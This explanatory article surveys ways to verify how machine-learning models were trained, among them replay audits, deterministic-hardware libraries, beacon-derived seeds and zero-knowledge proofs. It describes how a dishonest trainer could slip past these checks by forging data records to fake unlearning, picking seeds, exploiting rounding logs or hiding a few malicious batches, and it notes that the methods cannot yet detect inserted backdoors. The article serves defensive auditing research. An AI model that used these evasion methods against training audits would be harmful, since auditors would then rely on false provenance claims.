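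The verifier can check that the initial weights and the order follow from the data. The trainer can still choose among seeds, so the scheme protects against a false dataset much better than against a selected seed. Replacing the trainer's 32-bit number with a later beacon value would address both problems.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested their checks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of text). The memorisation tests calculate the loss four times for each of 1% of the examples. Each calculation takes about a third as much computation as a training update, so the tests add 4 × 0.01/3, or 1.3%, to the original computation. Replaying suspicious segments takes additional computation.

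The tests caught records that joined two unrelated runs, and records with invented checkpoints between them. They missed secretly added data, which the verifier could detect only by replaying the segment. A spike in the size of the weight change can suggest which segments to replay, but the researchers concede that small additions in a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

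### Different data, nearly the same update

Even a record that passes every replay may not identify the data used in training. For a model with one weight θ and the loss (θ − x)²/2 for example x, the gradient of a batch is θ minus the average of its examples, so the batches {1, 3} and {2, 2} produce the same update. A trainer could use the first batch, record the second, and still pass the replay.

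Suppose someone demands that a company remove their photograph from a model. The company can respond with data forging. For each batch that contained the photograph, it looks for a batch without it that gives nearly the same update, and records that one instead. The weights don't change, but the new record seems to show that the model never used the photograph. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi and colleagues adapted the gradient matching of Shumailov and colleagues to neural networks. With large enough batches, Thudi and colleagues matched updates to within about 10^−6, not counting hardware noise.

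Researchers disagree about how practical data forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) concludes that existing attacks are easy to detect because the forged gradients aren't close enough to the originals. Infinitely many batches may have the same gradient, but the forger needs one made of permissible inputs, such as valid pixel values. *zkUnlearner* (2025) still treats forging as a threat to proofs that a model has forgotten data, and proposes defences against two published methods, one in which the forger controls the random sampling and another in which the forger replaces each example with its nearest neighbour of the same class.

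How serious the threat is depends largely on the tolerance ε. Weights that match to within 10^−6 pass if the verifier accepts differences of 10^−3, but fail if their hashes must agree. Deviations can also add up, so if each of 1,000 segments may deviate by ε, an attacker can move the weights by up to about 1,000ε in a chosen direction without failing a check.

The commit-then-draw protocol makes forging harder even with a tolerance. A forger needs to search many batches for a good match, but the seed determines which examples the record must show at each step.

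### Getting the same weights on different hardware

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding a second 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums in different ways, and the resulting small discrepancies grow over thousands of updates.

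*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes these discrepancies by calculating in 64-bit precision and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Two processors then almost always round to the same number. Occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs the direction in which it rounded values close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

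The researchers trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from scratch and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. With the log, runs on three types of graphics processor gave identical weights. Training with logging took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the auditor's run took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log needed about 20 megabytes per update for GPT-2, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for storing the weights as in Proof-of-Learning. For ResNet-50, it needed over 90 megabytes per update, or about 7 terabytes for the 78,200 updates in 100 epochs.

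The auditor repeats the whole run, so even one bad update makes the final hashes differ. To find that update, the auditor and the trainer compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the part where they first diverged, and so on. For 78,200 checkpoints this takes 17 comparisons, after which a judge has to repeat only one step.

In this scheme, the trainer declares the randomness by giving the auditor the seed and the generator, and the auditor checks that the run follows from them. Sharing a seed did not reproduce every draw, because PyTorch gave different values on different graphics processors for arrays of more than 40,960 random numbers. The researchers therefore had to generate dropout masks in smaller pieces.

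The rounding log also lets a dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's hardware pick either rounding direction whenever the two processors disagree, so n disagreements allow 2^n models. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a limited set because an auditor makes only 20 to 25 corrections per update, but over the full ResNet-50 run that is around two million binary choices, far too many for a useful union bound. It is more reassuring that different hardware moved the final weights by a distance of only 1.1 on average, compared with 133 for a different data order. Those differences were accidental, though, and the researchers leave open how much someone could achieve by choosing the rounding deliberately.

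Fixing the order of every calculation removes that choice. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. RepOps added about 60% to the training time of a Llama model with roughly one billion parameters. In Verde, at least two providers train the same model and a referee settles any disagreement, so the total computation is at least double that of one run.

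### A complete run that others can replay

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or processor and check whether the result matches exactly.

The data order doesn't depend on how many processors take part. One generator picks the source of the next document, and others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. For random values such as the initial weights, the software computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so every device gets the same value.

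Training Open-1B took 29.5 days on 48 H100 processors. The reproducible software ran about five times slower than standard PyTorch on the same cluster, so Donaghy and colleagues could train on only a tenth as many tokens as were used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B scored lower than OLMo 2 1B on most benchmarks.

Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 3.7 years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the work among many volunteers. The run has about 810 intervals between checkpoints, and each would take an H100 about 40 hours to replay. The final hash proves how the model was trained only once somebody has replayed every interval, although Donaghy and colleagues call it definitive proof. If volunteers replay 10% of the intervals, a single bad interval has a 90% chance of going undetected.

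Donaghy and colleagues declared a seed of 42 rather than drawing one at random. Programmers use 42 so often, as a joke, that it is unlikely to have come from a long search. But a trainer can keep a conventional seed and vary another input. The generator that shuffles each source also uses a hash of the source's name, so renaming "web" to "web pages" would produce a new order. Nothing suggests that Donaghy and colleagues did this, but they could have ruled it out by committing to the names before a beacon round and taking the seed from that round.

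### Proofs that reveal neither data nor weights

All these replays require the trainer to reveal the data and the model to somebody. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that limits this disclosure for proprietary models. The provider commits to hashes during training, and a secure enclave later repeats selected blocks of the calculation. The client has to trust the hardware, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the secret key from even one processor can destroy all the guarantees.

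Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead. The trainer produces a short string that lets the verifier check that the calculation was correct but reveals nothing else about the data or weights. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models built from decision trees, states the guarantee that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that matches the commitment and a model that the training algorithm derives from that dataset.

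For a randomised algorithm, that guarantee is incomplete if the trainer supplies the seed privately, because a valid proof then shows only that some seed leads to the model. The trainer could train 1,000 models with different seeds, keep the best and still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the verifier must require the proof to cover the calculation of the seed from the beacon value b, the commitment c and the secret r as well. The trainer can then keep r hidden even from the verifier.

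Proving a full training run still takes a very long time. According to figures quoted by Srivastava and colleagues, Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took 22 minutes to prove one update of a simplified VGG-11 network with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images. At that speed, 100 epochs of CIFAR-10 would take 13 years. Srivastava and colleagues' own method needed six seconds per update for training and auditing, but it reveals everything to the auditor.

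Fine-tuning may be more manageable with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, and verification in under 200 milliseconds. At 31 seconds each, 1,000 steps would take under nine hours. These figures need independent confirmation, particularly because LoRA still runs every example through the whole frozen model.

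Their system also proves how the software selected the batches. In public mode anyone can recompute the selection, while private mode hides which examples were used. Of these systems, it comes closest to verified randomness, but a proof of correct sampling doesn't show that the seed was chosen honestly. A trainer who can try several seeds before starting can produce a valid proof for any of them.

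*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the work of proving each update by proving properties of the finished model, such as its loss on chosen data. The size of the proof then doesn't depend on the length of training. But the proof provides no evidence about the random draws, since a model trained with a selected seed or a malicious data order can have the same loss as an honestly trained one.

### What is affordable now

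The table compares the main systems. "Declared" means the verifier can check whether the run followed from the stated random choices, but not whether the trainer selected them.

| System | Model tested | Cost | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-of-Learning* | GPT-2, in a later comparison | 2.78 GB of stored weights per update | Declared order |
| *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* | 124 million parameters | 1.3% of training, plus replays | Order tied to the data, seed still selectable |
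| Srivastava and colleagues | Up to 117 million parameters | Training 1.2–1.4 times slower, plus a full second run | Declared seed |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion parameters | Training about 5 times slower, plus replays | Declared seed |
| Xia and colleagues | LoRA on 7 to 14 billion parameters | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion, plus replays | Declared; a beacon picks the audited steps |
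| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per update | Depends on who fixes the seed |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA on language models | 17–31 seconds per step | Batch selection proved from a seed |

Committing to the data and taking the seed from a beacon are practical at any scale. The beacon value is free, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second can hash Open-1B's 400 billion tokens, which occupy about 1.6 terabytes at four bytes each, in about half an hour.

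Exact replay is practical for fine-tuning. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, 100 steps of LoRA on a model with 7 billion parameters took six minutes, and the auditor needed about two and a half minutes to replay 34 steps and find a false report. They also reproduced all 300 steps of a run with 14 billion parameters bit for bit. However, the auditor needs the same type of processor and the same software as the trainer. The prototype selected the steps to audit using randomness from the auditor's own computer rather than from drand, so an outsider would have to trust that the auditor had not chosen them deliberately.

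Exact replay of pretraining has worked for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, at about five times the usual cost. A developer who can't afford that for a larger model can still commit to the data, take the seed from a beacon, publish hashes of the batches and checkpoints, and allow replays that match within a tolerance. This would prevent the developer from choosing the seed after seeing its effect, but it would not reliably catch a few malicious batches hidden in one segment.
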